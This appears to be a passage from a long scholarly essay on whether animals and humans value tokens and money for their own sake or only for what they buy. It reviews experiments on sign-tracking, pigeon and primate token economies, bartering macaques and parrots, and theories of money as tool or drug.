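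### Wanting a cue more than it predicts

Flagel and colleagues interpret their results in terms of incentive salience, the property that makes a cue attractive and wanted. Berridge (2009) divides reward into three separable parts: liking, the pleasure of having something; wanting, which is incentive salience; and learning what predicts what. On this view, a rat can want a cue more than the cue's prediction of food justifies, and can want something it doesn't like.

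Meyer, Cogan and Robinson, in *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, list three signs of incentive salience. The animal approaches the cue, it learns new actions to get the cue, and the cue motivates it to seek the reward or work harder for it.

A simple way to picture the difference from a stored value is to write

pull of the cue = k × V,

where V is the stored value and k depends on the animal and on the present state of its brain. If V is 0.875 and k is 1, the cue attracts the rat exactly as much as the expected food warrants. If a drug doubles k, the pull rises to 1.75 at once, although the rat has learned nothing new and expects no more food. A goal-tracker would have a low k for the lever. In this version a cue still isn't an end in itself, because if enough experience without food brings V down to 0, the pull is 0 whatever k is.

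Two studies from 2025 changed the state of the brain directly. In one, *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, Leonard, Elam and colleagues (2025) trained 26 mice to press a lever for sugar water, which came with a tone and a light after an average of 11 presses. Later, 11 presses produced only a one-second tone and light, and sugar water came with every fourth cue, so each serving took 44 presses. If nicotine raises k, it should increase pressing more in the second arrangement than in the first.

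Nicotine didn't reliably change pressing for sugar at any dose. Across the whole group, it didn't increase pressing for the cues either, and the highest dose reduced it. But the quarter of the mice that normally pressed slowest for the cues pressed faster on nicotine. A drug that blocks nicotine's receptors removed this effect, so the increase wasn't entirely due to some slow mice having been first measured on a bad day. In the slow mice, nicotine also increased the dopamine response to the cue in the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits.

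Leonard and colleagues then delivered the cues about every 20 seconds whatever the mice did, and kept the number of presses required for sugar the same. Nicotine no longer made the slow mice press faster, so it hadn't just made them more active. The faster mice pressed less once pressing no longer produced the cues, while the slow mice carried on as before. Nicotine seems to have given the cue some influence over the mice that had largely ignored it. But the cues also marked progress towards sugar, so nicotine may have made the mice pay more attention to that information rather than want the cue more.

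In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) made cells in rats' central amygdala sensitive to light, and a laser switched the cells on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. In one group the laser activated cells of all types, and in another only those with the D1 dopamine receptor. Ordinary rats soon left the rod alone. The stimulated rats touched it about 14 times a session and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though they often flinched. When the laser stayed off for a day, most of the attraction disappeared.

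Some rats that never worked for the laser by itself still kept returning to the rod, and a similar rod that came with the laser but gave no shocks attracted stimulated rats no more than it attracted ordinary rats. So the rats probably weren't putting up with the shocks to get the laser. Nguyen and Berridge think the rats wanted the rod as a cue, rather than the shocks themselves.

A sound had also come on with the laser near the rod. In a later test in a different chamber, without the rod, nose pokes in one hole produced this sound on one day and a sound the rats knew from their home cages on another. The eight rats in the first group averaged 13 pokes on the day with the sound paired with the laser and 8.75 on the day with the home-cage sound. The six in the D1 group averaged 34.67 and 17. Both differences were near the threshold for statistical significance.

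The rats also poked the hole that did nothing as often as the one that produced the sound, averaging 6.5 pokes in each in the first group. A control lever is meant to reveal this problem. The rats had only one half-hour session with each sound, which may have been too little time to learn which hole worked. Rats in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory did learn to tell the holes apart. Taken alone, the 2025 test shows that the sound made the rats more active, but not that they were working to hear it. The evidence that they wanted the rod itself is much stronger.

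### What the animal brings with it

Incentive salience explains why an animal might be drawn to a coin or a lever, but not why a raccoon rubs the coin, a pig roots it and a rat chews it. To explain these behaviors, we need something like the Brelands' inborn routines, set off by an object the animal has learned to connect with food. The routine also depends on the object. The chickens ate from a feeder, but they chased a rolling ball as they might chase an insect.

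This suggests that sign-trackers may poke a hole to bring back the lever because they want to gnaw it, in which case the reinforcer is partly the chance to perform a routine. Conditioned reinforcement doesn't depend on having something to handle, since rats can't gnaw a tone and those in the last section worked for plain cues too. But the extra work that sign-trackers do for a lever might depend on it. Meyer and colleagues compared a lever with a tone for this sort of reason, and concluded that the form of a cue affects how much incentive salience it gains.

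A pig presumably doesn't treat wooden coins as food when it first sees them, since the Brelands' pigs carried theirs neatly for weeks. The pig learns that the coins go with food, and the rest of what it does with them comes from its inborn routines.

A learner without such routines might well learn the first part, but nothing would then make it root. In the earlier calculation, a learner that had only stored values and had tried both keeping and dropping the coin would drop it at once. It would hold on only if someone gave it a reward for holding, or some other tendency that doesn't come from the food. The raccoon's miserly behavior is therefore poor evidence that a learner of this kind would cling to its tokens. The sign-trackers' extra work for the lever is somewhat better evidence, but only to the extent that they would do the same for a cue they couldn't chew.

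## Tokens that buy several goods, and the saving of tokens

The Brelands' coins bought only food, so they were of little use to an animal that wasn't hungry. Money buys so many things that it is useful to almost anyone. In 1953 Skinner called a reinforcer of this kind generalized, meaning that it owes its effect to two or more other reinforcers. He expected it to be stronger and more durable than a reinforcer tied to a single good, because the learner will usually lack at least one of the goods it leads to. In a passage that Hackenberg quotes, Skinner wrote that "the momentary condition of the organism is not likely to be important."

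Suppose food is worth 10 to a hungry animal and nothing to a full one, and the same goes for water and thirst. The animal earns a token today and spends it tomorrow, when it is equally likely to be hungry or thirsty, but not both. A food token is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and so is a water token. A token that buys either is worth 10. But if the animal already knows it will be hungry, a food token is also worth 10, so the more general token is worth more only when the animal has to earn it before knowing what it will need.

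Learners with very different aims can all have a use for a general resource, such as a token that buys many goods. This also makes it harder to tell whether a learner wants the resource as a means or as an end. Extinction and devaluation tests both depend on making the token useless, which is rarely the case when it buys many goods.

### Pigeons that could buy food or water

Wolfe's chimpanzees had one colour of chip for food and another for water, but no chip that bought both. A few experiments in the 1960s looked for generalized reinforcement in animals and found only weak, short-lived effects, perhaps because they used a brief signal that ended before the food or water came. DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, used lights as tokens, which stayed on until the bird spent them.

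The chamber had a food hopper at one end and a water cup at the other, with a row of token lights above each. Green tokens bought food, red tokens bought water, and white tokens bought either. The six pigeons could sometimes earn tokens only at the food end (green or white) and sometimes only at the water end (red or white). Each token took one peck to earn. The birds had plenty of food in their home cages but little or no water.

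At the food end, the birds earned about two white tokens for every green one, and usually walked across the chamber to spend the white ones on water. This is expected, since thirsty birds had no other way to earn water there. The choice at the water end is more informative, because red and white tokens were equally hard to earn and both bought water. Four of the six birds mostly chose white. On average the birds earned 3.65 white tokens for each red one, but the ratio for individual birds ranged from 0.35 to 10.04.

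A bird that wanted only water had no reason to prefer white, so the preference suggests that the white tokens had some additional appeal. A simpler explanation is that the birds had learned to peck white wherever they saw it. Pecking a white key led to water at both ends of the chamber, while the red key was available at only one, so this habit would work well and would also look like a preference for white at the water end.

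DeFulio and colleagues then varied the number of pecks needed to earn each type of token. When the birds were short of food and the requirement for coloured tokens rose from one peck to 25, the birds stopped earning them altogether and switched to white tokens, which still took one peck. When the requirement for white tokens rose instead, it had to reach up to 100 pecks to produce a similar drop. The layout could again explain much of this apparent attachment to white tokens. At the food end, a hungry bird could always replace a 25-peck green token with a one-peck white one, but at the water end only white tokens bought food, so they had no substitute.

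The paper also compares elasticities, which divide the proportional change in tokens earned by the proportional change in price. If birds stop earning a token completely, its elasticity is about −0.04 when the price has risen to 25 pecks and about −0.01 when it has risen to 100. White tokens therefore look less sensitive to price partly because their price went higher. But DeFulio and colleagues report an even larger difference between the token types over the same price range, so the higher price doesn't fully explain it.

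In these experiments the birds lacked only one good at a time. DeFulio and colleagues acknowledge that this made the white tokens more like ordinary food or water tokens than like money.

In *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers* (Tan and Hackenberg, 2015), six other pigeons had to earn both their food and their water in daily three-hour sessions, so both needs mattered. The birds chose between two types of token at a time. Both types required the same number of pecks, which rose in steps from one to as many as 1,500. The birds preferred food tokens to white tokens, which were the general ones, and white tokens to water tokens. A general token is therefore not always the stronger reinforcer.

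The birds' purchases explain the order. When the alternative to white was a food token, they spent most of their white tokens on water, and when it was a water token, they spent most of them on food. Suppose a bird needs eight helpings of food for every two of water. If it can choose between food and white tokens, it will earn eight food tokens and two white ones. If it can choose between water and white tokens, it will earn two water tokens and eight white ones. It therefore earns fewer white tokens than food tokens but more white tokens than water tokens, even though it has no preference for any of the colours themselves. Consistent with this, the proportion of food tokens was about the same whether the alternative was water or white.

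A white token also took one more peck to spend, because the bird had to choose between food and water. This gave the birds a small reason to buy food with food tokens, though it could hardly have mattered once a token took hundreds of pecks to earn. More importantly, the birds spent each token soon after earning it, when they could already tell whether they were hungry or thirsty. They never had to prepare for an unknown need, which is when a general token has an advantage.

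### Removing the need

In *Using progressive ratio schedules to evaluate tokens as generalized conditioned reinforcers*, Russell and colleagues (2018) studied three children with autism and developmental delays. On a progressive-ratio schedule, each reward requires more work than the one before, and the break point is the amount of work required when the child stops. Two of the three children had their highest break points when working for tokens, although the children tended to respond faster for snacks.

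Two children then had access to snacks before the sessions. Their break points for snacks fell, but those for tokens did not. Russell and colleagues conclude that the tokens were generalized reinforcers. The result in these two children matches Skinner's prediction, but a child who wanted tokens only for what they bought could have behaved the same way. If a snack is worth 10 and a toy 8, a token that buys either is worth 10. When the child is full and a snack is worth only 2, the token is still worth 8. The children did choose leisure items over snacks after eating.

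To find out whether tokens have any appeal beyond what they buy, an experimenter has to make all the goods less desirable at once. *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons* (Andrade and Hackenberg, 2017) describes a 1987 experiment that seemed to show such an appeal. A flashing light that had been paired with both food and water kept animals performing a task when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. But each session was a single probe of only five trials, so any value the light had stored had little time to fade.

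Andrade and Hackenberg ran much longer tests with four of the pigeons from the 2014 experiment. The birds could now earn every type of token at any time, for five pecks each. Three of the four mostly earned white tokens. When tokens at one end of the chamber required 50 pecks, most birds earned white tokens at the other end, where they still required five, and kept buying what they needed. The total number of tokens they earned and spent fell by only 18%.

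The birds earned an average of 236 tokens per session when they depended on the sessions for food and water, and 44 when they had free food and water between sessions. Their continued work doesn't show that they liked tokens for their own sake, since they still spent the tokens, mostly on food, and had no free food during the 90-minute sessions.

In another part of the experiment, the birds could still earn tokens, but the tokens bought nothing. All four birds soon earned very few, whether or not they had free food and water at home. If the tokens had become a fixed end, the birds would have kept earning them. Stored values easily explain the speed of the decline. Even with a learning rate of 0.01, 200 worthless exchanges would remove about 87% of a stored value, and the birds had been making more than 200 exchanges in a single session.

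The token lights may have contributed little in this experiment. With free food at home, the birds still worked at 78% of the previous rate when the lights no longer came on but pecking still led to food and water. Andrade and Hackenberg point out that other coloured signals remained and that a single peck could start an exchange, so the birds did not need the lights much.

In *Pigeons' choices with token stimuli in concurrent variable-interval schedules* (2013), other pigeons even preferred a key whose token lights they couldn't see to one whose lights were visible. *Rats' choices with token stimuli in concurrent variable-interval schedules* (2014) reports a slight preference in the same direction. Both papers interpret the lights mainly as signals of how far away food is. A nearly empty row would then be bad news, much like the first colour in Gollub's long chains.

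Rigoli judges that there is still no definitive proof that generalized reinforcers have special properties. Rigoli relies on older work, but the pigeon experiments give little reason to disagree. The best candidate for a special property is a preference for white tokens that can't be explained by their being easier to earn or more useful, and this preference wasn't stable. One bird came to strongly prefer red water tokens in the first experiment but mostly earned white tokens in the later one.

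### How many tokens a pigeon saves

Yankelevitz, Bullock and Hackenberg (2008), in *Reinforcer accumulation in a token-reinforcement context with pigeons*, let four pigeons decide how many tokens to collect before spending them. The birds pecked one key to earn tokens, which were lights. Once a bird had one token, it could peck a second key to open the exchange or keep earning, up to 12 tokens.

Opening the exchange is like a trip to the shops, which costs the same however much one buys. Suppose a token costs p pecks, opening the exchange costs e pecks, and the bird saves n tokens for each visit. Leaving out the peck that spends each token, and with one token buying one helping,

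pecks per helping of food = p + e/n.

If a pigeon needs one peck to earn a token and 50 to open the exchange, it makes 51 pecks per helping when it spends each token at once, but about 5 when it saves 12. If opening the exchange takes only one peck, saving 12 tokens reduces the pecks per helping from 2 to about 1.1, which is hardly worth the wait. Accordingly, the pigeons saved more tokens as the number of pecks needed to open the exchange rose from 1 to 250.

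They also saved less when each token took 10 pecks to earn instead of 1. The formula doesn't explain this, because saving reduces the pecks per helping by the same number whatever p is. The birds probably saved less because earning another token delayed their next food by more. If a bird has one token and opening the exchange takes 50 pecks, earning a second token first raises the pecks to its next food from 50 to 51 when tokens take one peck each, and to 60 when they take 10. Yankelevitz and colleagues found that a model based on both the pecks to the next helping and the average pecks per helping fitted the results reasonably well.

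The birds saved much less when the lights no longer showed how many tokens they had. DeFulio and colleagues found the same with water tokens, when only a brief tone marked each token earned. The lights may have been attractive, but they also let the birds keep count, and without a count it is hard for them to save for a larger purchase.

In *Behavioral economic analysis of pigeons' token accumulation and reinforcer demand*, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested six pigeons under a wider range of economic conditions. Saving varied with the work needed to earn tokens, the work needed to open the exchange and the size of the token payment. It depended less on the token price of food. This makes sense, because charging two tokens per helping doubles the whole price, p + e/n, but doesn't change the proportion of it that a bird can save by waiting. Free tokens also made less difference, whereas 30 free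 chips had made the chimpanzee Moos stop working early.

Most of this saving therefore follows from prices and delays. The method could hardly have detected a pigeon that likes having tokens. In the version that DeFulio and colleagues used, the exchange stayed open until the bird had spent all its tokens, so it couldn't keep a reserve for the next visit. The number of tokens saved measures only how long a pigeon will put off a meal to make it cheaper.

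### Monkeys that got their tokens back

Widholm and colleagues (2001), in *Stock optimizing in choice when a token deposit is the operant*, gave two monkeys a choice that comes closer to keeping wealth. The monkeys earned their daily food by putting tokens into either of two slots. One slot kept the tokens, and the other dropped them into a bin where the monkey could pick them up and use them again. When both slots gave two food pellets for every five tokens, both monkeys preferred the slot that returned the tokens.

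The slot that returned the tokens then required more deposits for food. The monkeys still preferred this slot when it required three or six deposits and the other required two. They switched only when it required twelve.

The more expensive slot gives less food per deposit, but it can bring more food in total because it returns the tokens. Suppose a monkey has 30 tokens and each payment is two pellets. At two deposits per payment, the slot that keeps the tokens gives 30 pellets before the monkey runs out. At six deposits per payment, the other slot gives only 10 pellets for every 30 deposits, but the monkey can use the same tokens again. It has 30 pellets after three rounds and 60 after six.

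Widholm and colleagues call this stock optimizing, because the monkeys chose to increase the total number of rewards even though the rewards came more slowly. Silberberg, Bauman and Hursh (1993) had used the term for monkeys that earned their daily food by pressing a key. The switch at twelve deposits also fits this explanation, since a monkey would then need six rounds to match the 30 pellets, and may be too hungry or have too little time to wait.

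A monkey that simply liked having tokens would also prefer the slot that returned them, and might stop choosing it if that meant losing too much food. The experimenters could have separated the two explanations by supplying far more tokens than a monkey could use in a session. Getting tokens back would then bring no extra food, so a monkey that still gave up food to get them back would probably like the tokens themselves to some degree. The choice also doesn't show that monkeys readily plan for future purchases, and other monkeys have failed to collect tokens for later use.

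### Working for tokens on a psychiatric ward

In the 1960s the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin set up a token economy for adult patients on a psychiatric ward. According to Hackenberg, the patients earned tokens for doing jobs and looking after themselves. Three times a day they could exchange the tokens for things they liked, such as cigarettes, snacks and passes to leave the hospital grounds. When Ayllon and Azrin gave out the tokens regardless of work, the patients stopped working.

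This shows that the patients had been working for payment, not mainly because they enjoyed the jobs or wanted to please the staff. It doesn't show why they wanted the tokens. The free tokens still bought cigarettes, so they were as useful as before. But a patient who wanted tokens for their own sake would also have stopped, because working no longer earned extra tokens.

Token economies later spread to classrooms, prisons and clinics. In a group home for delinquent adolescents, staff rewarded the adolescents for putting tokens into a savings account and let them spend the tokens every Friday. Because staff rewarded saving, it doesn't show that the adolescents had come to love having tokens.

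Hackenberg reports that earned tokens are valued more than free ones, and that losing them is more aversive. This is one effect that purchasing power alone can't explain, because both kinds of token buy the same goods. But the effort of earning them could explain the difference, and someone can value what they have worked for without wanting tokens in general.

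## Monkeys and apes that trade

The pigeons in the last section had to decide how many tokens to earn and when to spend them. An animal that barters with people also has to decide which token to give up for which good. If it values a token for its own sake, it should be reluctant to trade that token away, even when the token is worth a lot to the person it trades with.

### Handing over the right token

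Brosnan and de Waal (2004), in *A Concept of Value during Experimental Exchange in Brown Capuchin Monkeys*, taught five male and five female capuchins to trade a metal washer for a Froot Loop (a sweet cereal) and a piece of plastic pipe for a bit of green pepper. Each monkey traded each kind of token 50 times. The monkeys chose the cereal over the pepper 95% of the time and the washer over the pipe 78% of the time.

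In the barter test, the experimenter held up one of the two foods and put a washer and a pipe in front of the monkey. The monkey got the food only if it handed over the matching token. Over 100 trials, the monkeys gave the right token about half the time, no better than chance. The females favored the washer, giving it in 80% of trials and hardly more often for cereal than for pepper. A monkey that always gave the washer would be right half the time, because each food was on offer in half the trials. The males gave the washer in 45% of trials.

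A monkey that always gives the washer does quite well if it has a fresh washer for every trial, because it gets all the cereal and misses only the pepper. Brosnan and de Waal therefore also gave each monkey just five washers and five pipes for ten exchanges. The monkeys still matched the token to the food only about half the time, and the females still tended to give their washers first.

Brosnan and de Waal (2005), in *Responses to a simple barter task in chimpanzees, Pan troglodytes*, ran almost the same test with nine chimpanzees, eight of them female. A red striped tube could be traded for a grape and a black tube for a piece of squash. With unlimited tokens, the chimpanzees gave the red tube 87% of the time and the tube that matched the food on offer 54% of the time. They gave the red tube slightly more often when a grape was on offer (91%) than when squash was (83%), so they weren't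 ignoring the food completely.

When the chimpanzees had only three tubes of each colour for three grapes and three pieces of squash, they gave an average of 2.5 red tubes in the first three exchanges. Matching tube colour to food would have earned them all six foods. Giving the red tubes first earns only three on average if the foods come in random order, which is no better than handing over tubes at random.

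In the preference tests, the animals chose the washer or the red tube, and in the barter tests, the female capuchins and the chimpanzees traded that same token first. An animal that wanted red tubes for their own sake would have kept them and traded black ones instead.

It is harder to say whether the animals were planning. Brosnan and de Waal think they had probably learned only that one token was better than the other, not what each one bought. This is close to a cached value. None of the animals was hungry, so they may instead have known what each token bought and not cared about the pepper or squash. But a chimpanzee that cared only about grapes should have saved its three red tubes for the three grapes, and these chimpanzees spent most of theirs early. Alternatively, they may have been asking for a grape by offering the tube that normally bought one.

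The barter test may also have been harder than it looks. In training, the animals went from a token to its food, but in the test they had to go from a food to its token. Many animals find it difficult to reverse a learned relation like this, so a chimpanzee could know that a red token gets grapes and still not connect a grape with the red token.

In a third experiment, Brosnan and de Waal, in *Socially Learned Preferences for Differentially Rewarded Tokens in the Brown Capuchin Monkey*, let eight capuchins watch another monkey trade. When the tokens were new to them, the watchers saw ten exchanges with each and came to prefer the one that bought cereal. But when the tokens were familiar and the experimenters had swapped their values, the watchers didn't change their preference. A planner that had paid attention should have switched, but a value estimate built up over many of a monkey's own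 trades might well outweigh a few trades by another monkey.

### Choosing between tokens and between foods

If tokens stand for foods, choices between tokens should match choices between the foods. Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008) tested this with five capuchins in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*. The monkeys first chose between different amounts of two foods. A monkey that is as likely to take one piece of the first food as two pieces of the second values the first twice as much.

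In one session, a Cheerio was worth 0.9 pieces of dried pineapple, and a piece of pineapple was worth 2.4 Rice Krispies. A Cheerio should then be worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 Rice Krispies, and the measured value was 2.2. Choices that are consistent in this way are called transitive. The monkeys' choices were transitive in 23 of the 24 sessions in which Addessi and colleagues could measure all three values.

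The monkeys then learned to trade three kinds of token for the three foods, and chose between different numbers of tokens. Their choices were transitive in all 12 sessions that allowed a full measurement. In the other 13, a monkey always took the same kind of token in at least one of the three comparisons, however many of the other kind it was offered. These choices could still be transitive. In one such session, a token of the best kind was worth 2.8 of the middle kind, and a middle token was worth 4.3 of the lowest. The best token should therefore have been worth about 12 of the lowest, but the monkey was never offered more than six.

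The monkeys valued the preferred food more, relative to the other food, when they chose between tokens than when they chose between the foods themselves. A general liking for having tokens would have had the opposite effect. If one food is worth 4 and another 1, and having any token adds 1, the tokens are worth 5 and 2. The ratio falls from 4 to 2.5, so several lower-value tokens become more attractive relative to one higher-value token. The monkeys could still have had a special liking for the token that stood for their favourite food.

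Delay is a simpler explanation. The monkeys had to trade their tokens one at a time, and each trade took a few seconds. If each further exchange reduces the value of the next piece of food by a tenth, six low-value tokens are worth 4.7 pieces instead of 6. Addessi and colleagues couldn't rule this out. They also suggest that the monkeys may have focused on the type of token and neglected the number.

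### Prices and gambles

Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, gave a colony of capuchins something closer to an economy. The monkeys had learned to exchange small metal tokens for food. They traded with the experimenters through openings in a separate cage, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkey Business* calls a "monkey marketplace".

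The researchers then changed the prices of foods and the monkeys' wealth. Chen and colleagues report that the capuchins reacted rationally to both changes. A rational buyer will usually buy more apple, for example, if a token suddenly buys twice as much of it. So the monkeys cared what their tokens would buy, as they should if the tokens were a means to food. The result is better evidence that the monkeys did not value tokens as ends than that they planned their purchases, because a learner that slowly corrected a stored value for each purchase would eventually make the same adjustment.

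The capuchins behaved less rationally in the gambles. Suppose one trader shows a monkey one piece of apple and half the time adds a second, while another shows two pieces and half the time takes one away. Both give 1.5 pieces on average. A monkey that prefers the first trader is judging what it gets against what it first saw, which economists call reference dependence. It is also giving losses more weight than equal gains, which they call loss aversion. Chen and colleagues found both biases and, because the capuchins had little experience of money or trade, suggest that loss aversion may be innate.

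Alan Silberberg and colleagues disputed this in 2008. Based on further experiments with monkeys and people, they argued that the food took longer to arrive with some options than with others, and that this difference could explain the monkeys' choices without loss aversion. Whichever explanation is right, the monkeys stood to lose apple in these gambles, so their choices don't show that they dislike parting with tokens.

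### Collecting tokens for later

In all these experiments, the animals could trade their tokens almost at once. Bourjade, Thierry and colleagues (2012), in *Are monkeys able to plan for future exchange?*, tested whether two capuchins and four Tonkean macaques would collect tokens they could use only later and in another room.

The monkeys first learned that they could trade a copper pipe bend for food, but not a plastic stick or a metal ring. For several weeks they traded at the same time every day in the same compartment, where the tokens were provided. The experimenters then hung a box with 12 of each kind of token in the neighbouring compartment for ten minutes. After another half hour, the monkey moved to the trading compartment, where the experimenter came and held out a hand, and it got nothing if it hadn't brought a copper bend.

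Of the three monkeys that took this first test, one macaque succeeded once in ten days, with a single token. Bourjade and colleagues then shortened the collection period to five minutes and the wait to twenty minutes, and tested all six monkeys. Only Rosy, a capuchin, succeeded, on two days out of ten. Across all her tests, she brought a copper bend on 7 days out of 25, never more than one at a time, and she never brought a stick or a ring. Three of the six monkeys never succeeded.

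The monkeys knew the copper bends were for trading. In one version, the experimenter opened the door during the trading session, and all four monkeys tested learned to go back and fetch the bends. In another, the exchange began as soon as the tokens appeared, and two of the three monkeys that had always failed now brought copper bends every time, nearly always all 12.

They also handled the copper bends far more than the other objects during the wait. In the 25-minute test, Rosy handled copper bends about 48 times a day, and sticks and rings only two or three times each. If the monkeys had wanted the bends for their own sake, they would have had good reason to take them through the door, and would have passed the test without any planning. Bourjade and colleagues decided against using new tokens in each trial partly because a monkey might carry an attractive new object around for hours and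 succeed by accident. The familiar bends evidently weren't that attractive, since the monkeys played with them but usually left them behind.

Great apes have done better, though not consistently. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Dufour and Sterck in which chimpanzees saved tools but did not save tokens to exchange an hour later. Osvath and Persson tested two chimpanzees and two orangutans that were used to trading with people, and found that both species could delay an exchange. Bourjade, Call and colleagues found a difference between species, which they reported in *Bonobos and orangutans, but not chimpanzees, flexibly plan for the future*.

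Chimpanzees do carry tokens when the exchange is already open. Hopper (2015), in *Captive chimpanzee foraging in a social setting*, reports on six zoo chimpanzees that could trade plastic tubes for carrot where they picked the tubes up, or carry them at least ten metres to trade for grapes. Once practised, they traded more tubes for grapes. Some carried several tubes at once to save walking, and some took tubes from others. When the experimenters moved the carrot trade so that both foods required a walk, the chimpanzees traded less, although the tubes were still free.

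### Macaques that hold phones to ransom

Around the Uluwatu Temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques snatch glasses, sandals and phones from visitors and return them, usually to temple staff, in exchange for food. No experimenter taught them this, and they have probably been doing it for at least 30 years. Leca, Gunst and colleagues filmed thousands of robberies over a year for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021).

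Leca and colleagues measured how much people valued each type of object by how often someone tried to buy it back. People tried to buy back 8% of stolen empty containers, such as phone cases and plastic bottles, about 75% of stolen hats or shoes, 91% of stolen glasses and 99% of stolen phones, cameras or wallets.

Juvenile monkeys succeeded in 39% of robbery attempts and adults in 69%. The difference may partly reflect strength, since it is hard to pull a sandal off a tourist's foot. When a visitor had two objects of different value within reach, adolescent and adult monkeys tended to go for the more valuable one, while juveniles showed no clear preference.

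Visitors may hold some objects more tightly than others, so the researchers also offered 15 monkeys a choice on a tray. One side held a hat or a shoe, and the other held a phone or a pair of glasses. Each monkey chose 16 times.

| Age group | Monkeys | Choices of phone or glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile | 5 | 45 of 80 |
| Adolescent | 5 | 68 of 80 |
| Adult | 5 | 70 of 80 |

The older macaques have probably learned which objects bring food, since the juveniles' near indifference suggests that a liking for shiny things isn't simply inborn. Leca and colleagues compared different monkeys instead of following the same ones as they grew up, so something else that changes with age could contribute.

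Adolescents and adults were also more likely to collect several pieces of food before letting go of a valuable object, such as a phone or glasses, than a less valuable one, such as a hat or shoe. The staff may have caused this, because people who badly want a phone back will keep offering food. That doesn't explain as easily why adults holding a more valuable object more often refused the food they liked least. But the monkeys didn't show every sign of bargaining, since they didn't refuse more offers before settling for a different kind of food when they held the more valuable object.

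The macaques' reluctance to let go looks a little like that of the Brelands' raccoon, but it makes sense as a means to food, because a macaque that holds on to a phone for longer may get an egg as well as a cracker.

### A token or the food itself

Researchers have also compared tokens with food by offering both at once. In an experiment by Beran and Evans, three chimpanzees that had learned to use symbols chose between a piece of food and a token for something better. According to Krasheninnikova, Höner and colleagues (2018), in *Economic Decision-Making in Parrots*, all three gave up the immediate food for the token. In a similar test by Judge and Essler, two of four capuchins did so when the food was their least favourite. When they liked the food fairly well, all four initially failed to choose the token.

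An animal that chooses the token may be showing patience or may simply like tokens, so the experimenter needs a control in which the token brings no extra food. Krasheninnikova and colleagues included several such controls in their experiment with 31 parrots of four species. The birds learned to exchange one token for a piece of walnut, another for a sunflower seed and a third for a kernel of dry corn, foods they preferred in that order. Each bird made every choice 20 times, and the researchers counted 15 or more choices of the better option as reliable.

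| Food offered | Token offered | Better option | Birds that reliably chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Walnut token | Token | 31 of 31 |
| Seed | Walnut token | Token | 31 of 31 |
| Corn | Seed token | Token | 19 of 31 |
| Seed | Corn token | Food | 30 of 31 |
| Seed | Seed token | Food | 24 of 31 |
| Walnut | Walnut token | Food | 21 of 31 |

The choice between a walnut and a token that can be exchanged for one is the most useful for detecting whether the bird likes the token itself. Suppose a walnut is worth 10 to the bird, and the wait and effort of an exchange reduce that by a tenth. If the bird values the token only for the walnut it brings, the token is worth 9, and the bird should take the walnut. If the bird also values having the token by an amount b, the token is worth 9 + b, and the bird should take the token whenever b is more than 1. The two-lever test proposed earlier for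 rats uses the same logic.

All 17 of the larger macaws reliably took the walnut, but only two of eight blue-headed macaws and two of six African grey parrots did. Krasheninnikova and colleagues suggest that the token had become valuable in itself to some of these birds. The greys may have enjoyed handling it, since some parrots are very fond of playing with objects.

However, most of the birds that failed this control chose more or less at random, as they would if an extra exchange took almost no effort and the two options were worth about the same to them. Only one bird, a grey parrot, reliably chose the token over the nut. It may have been following a rule such as "take the walnut token whenever you see it", which had worked in the other choices. Krasheninnikova and colleagues propose making the exchange slower or more laborious. If the exchange took four times as much effort and the parrot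 still chose the token, a mild liking for tokens could no longer explain its choice, though a habit might.

The three chimpanzees passed the same control, always taking the food on offer when the token stood for that same food. Their earlier preference for tokens therefore depended on the better food they could get in exchange.

Primates seem to treat tokens as a means of getting food. The barter tests suggest that they often do this by learning to prefer one object over another, without keeping track of which food it buys. But the tokens in these experiments nearly always still bought something, or had until very recently. None of the researchers permanently ended the exchange and then kept offering tokens for weeks, so a weak attachment to the tokens themselves could have gone unnoticed.

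## Human money: the tool theory and the drug theory

People work for money for decades, so if any animal comes to value tokens for their own sake, it should be humans. In *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), Lea and Webley pointed out that most strong human motives, such as hunger and the sex drive, serve survival or reproduction and have obvious relatives in other species. The desire for money has neither property. By their dating, money is only about 3,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a drive for it. People who grew up without money also start using it quickly when they move to a place that has it. The desire must therefore draw on older motives.

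The journal printed more than twenty commentaries with the article. In one of them, Adrian Furnham doubted that the motive to get money is so strong. He argued that pay does more to prevent dissatisfaction at work than to create satisfaction, and that many people associate money mainly with worry. In reply, Lea and Webley cited a 1953 experiment in which Schwab asked patients to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They lasted about 45 seconds, or about 75 with strong urging and in some cases hypnosis. When Schwab held out a $5 bill for beating their previous record, they lasted about 110 seconds, though having a target may also have helped. The result shows that people will put up with a lot for money, but it doesn't explain why they want it.

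### Two theories

According to the **tool theory**, people want money only because, and only to the extent that, they can exchange it for goods and services. A carpenter values a screwdriver for a similar reason. The goods have an ordinary biological appeal, so the desire for money needs no special explanation. The theory also allows for other uses of money, such as showing off or buying security.

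The **drug theory** compares money to things that attract an animal without providing the benefit that the attraction evolved to secure. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no sugar, and a greylag goose will sit on an Easter egg. A novel can make a reader cry over people who never existed, through the meaning of the text rather than its appearance. Lea and Webley call such a text a cognitive drug and suggest that money is another. Money would then act on motives that evolved for other things, without serving their function. The theory requires that money sometimes motivate people without serving any function, but not that it be addictive. Lea and Webley think the tool and drug theories are both partly true.

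These two theories correspond only partly to the three accounts of why a rat might press for a tone. A person who works out what money will buy is treating it as a tool, and a person who wants it for its own sake fits the drug theory. A cached value falls between the two. Someone could act on a stored estimate of what £20 is worth without thinking of anything to buy, and the money would still serve as a tool as long as the estimate was about right. If money lost its purchasing power, the same person would keep pursuing it until the estimate caught up.

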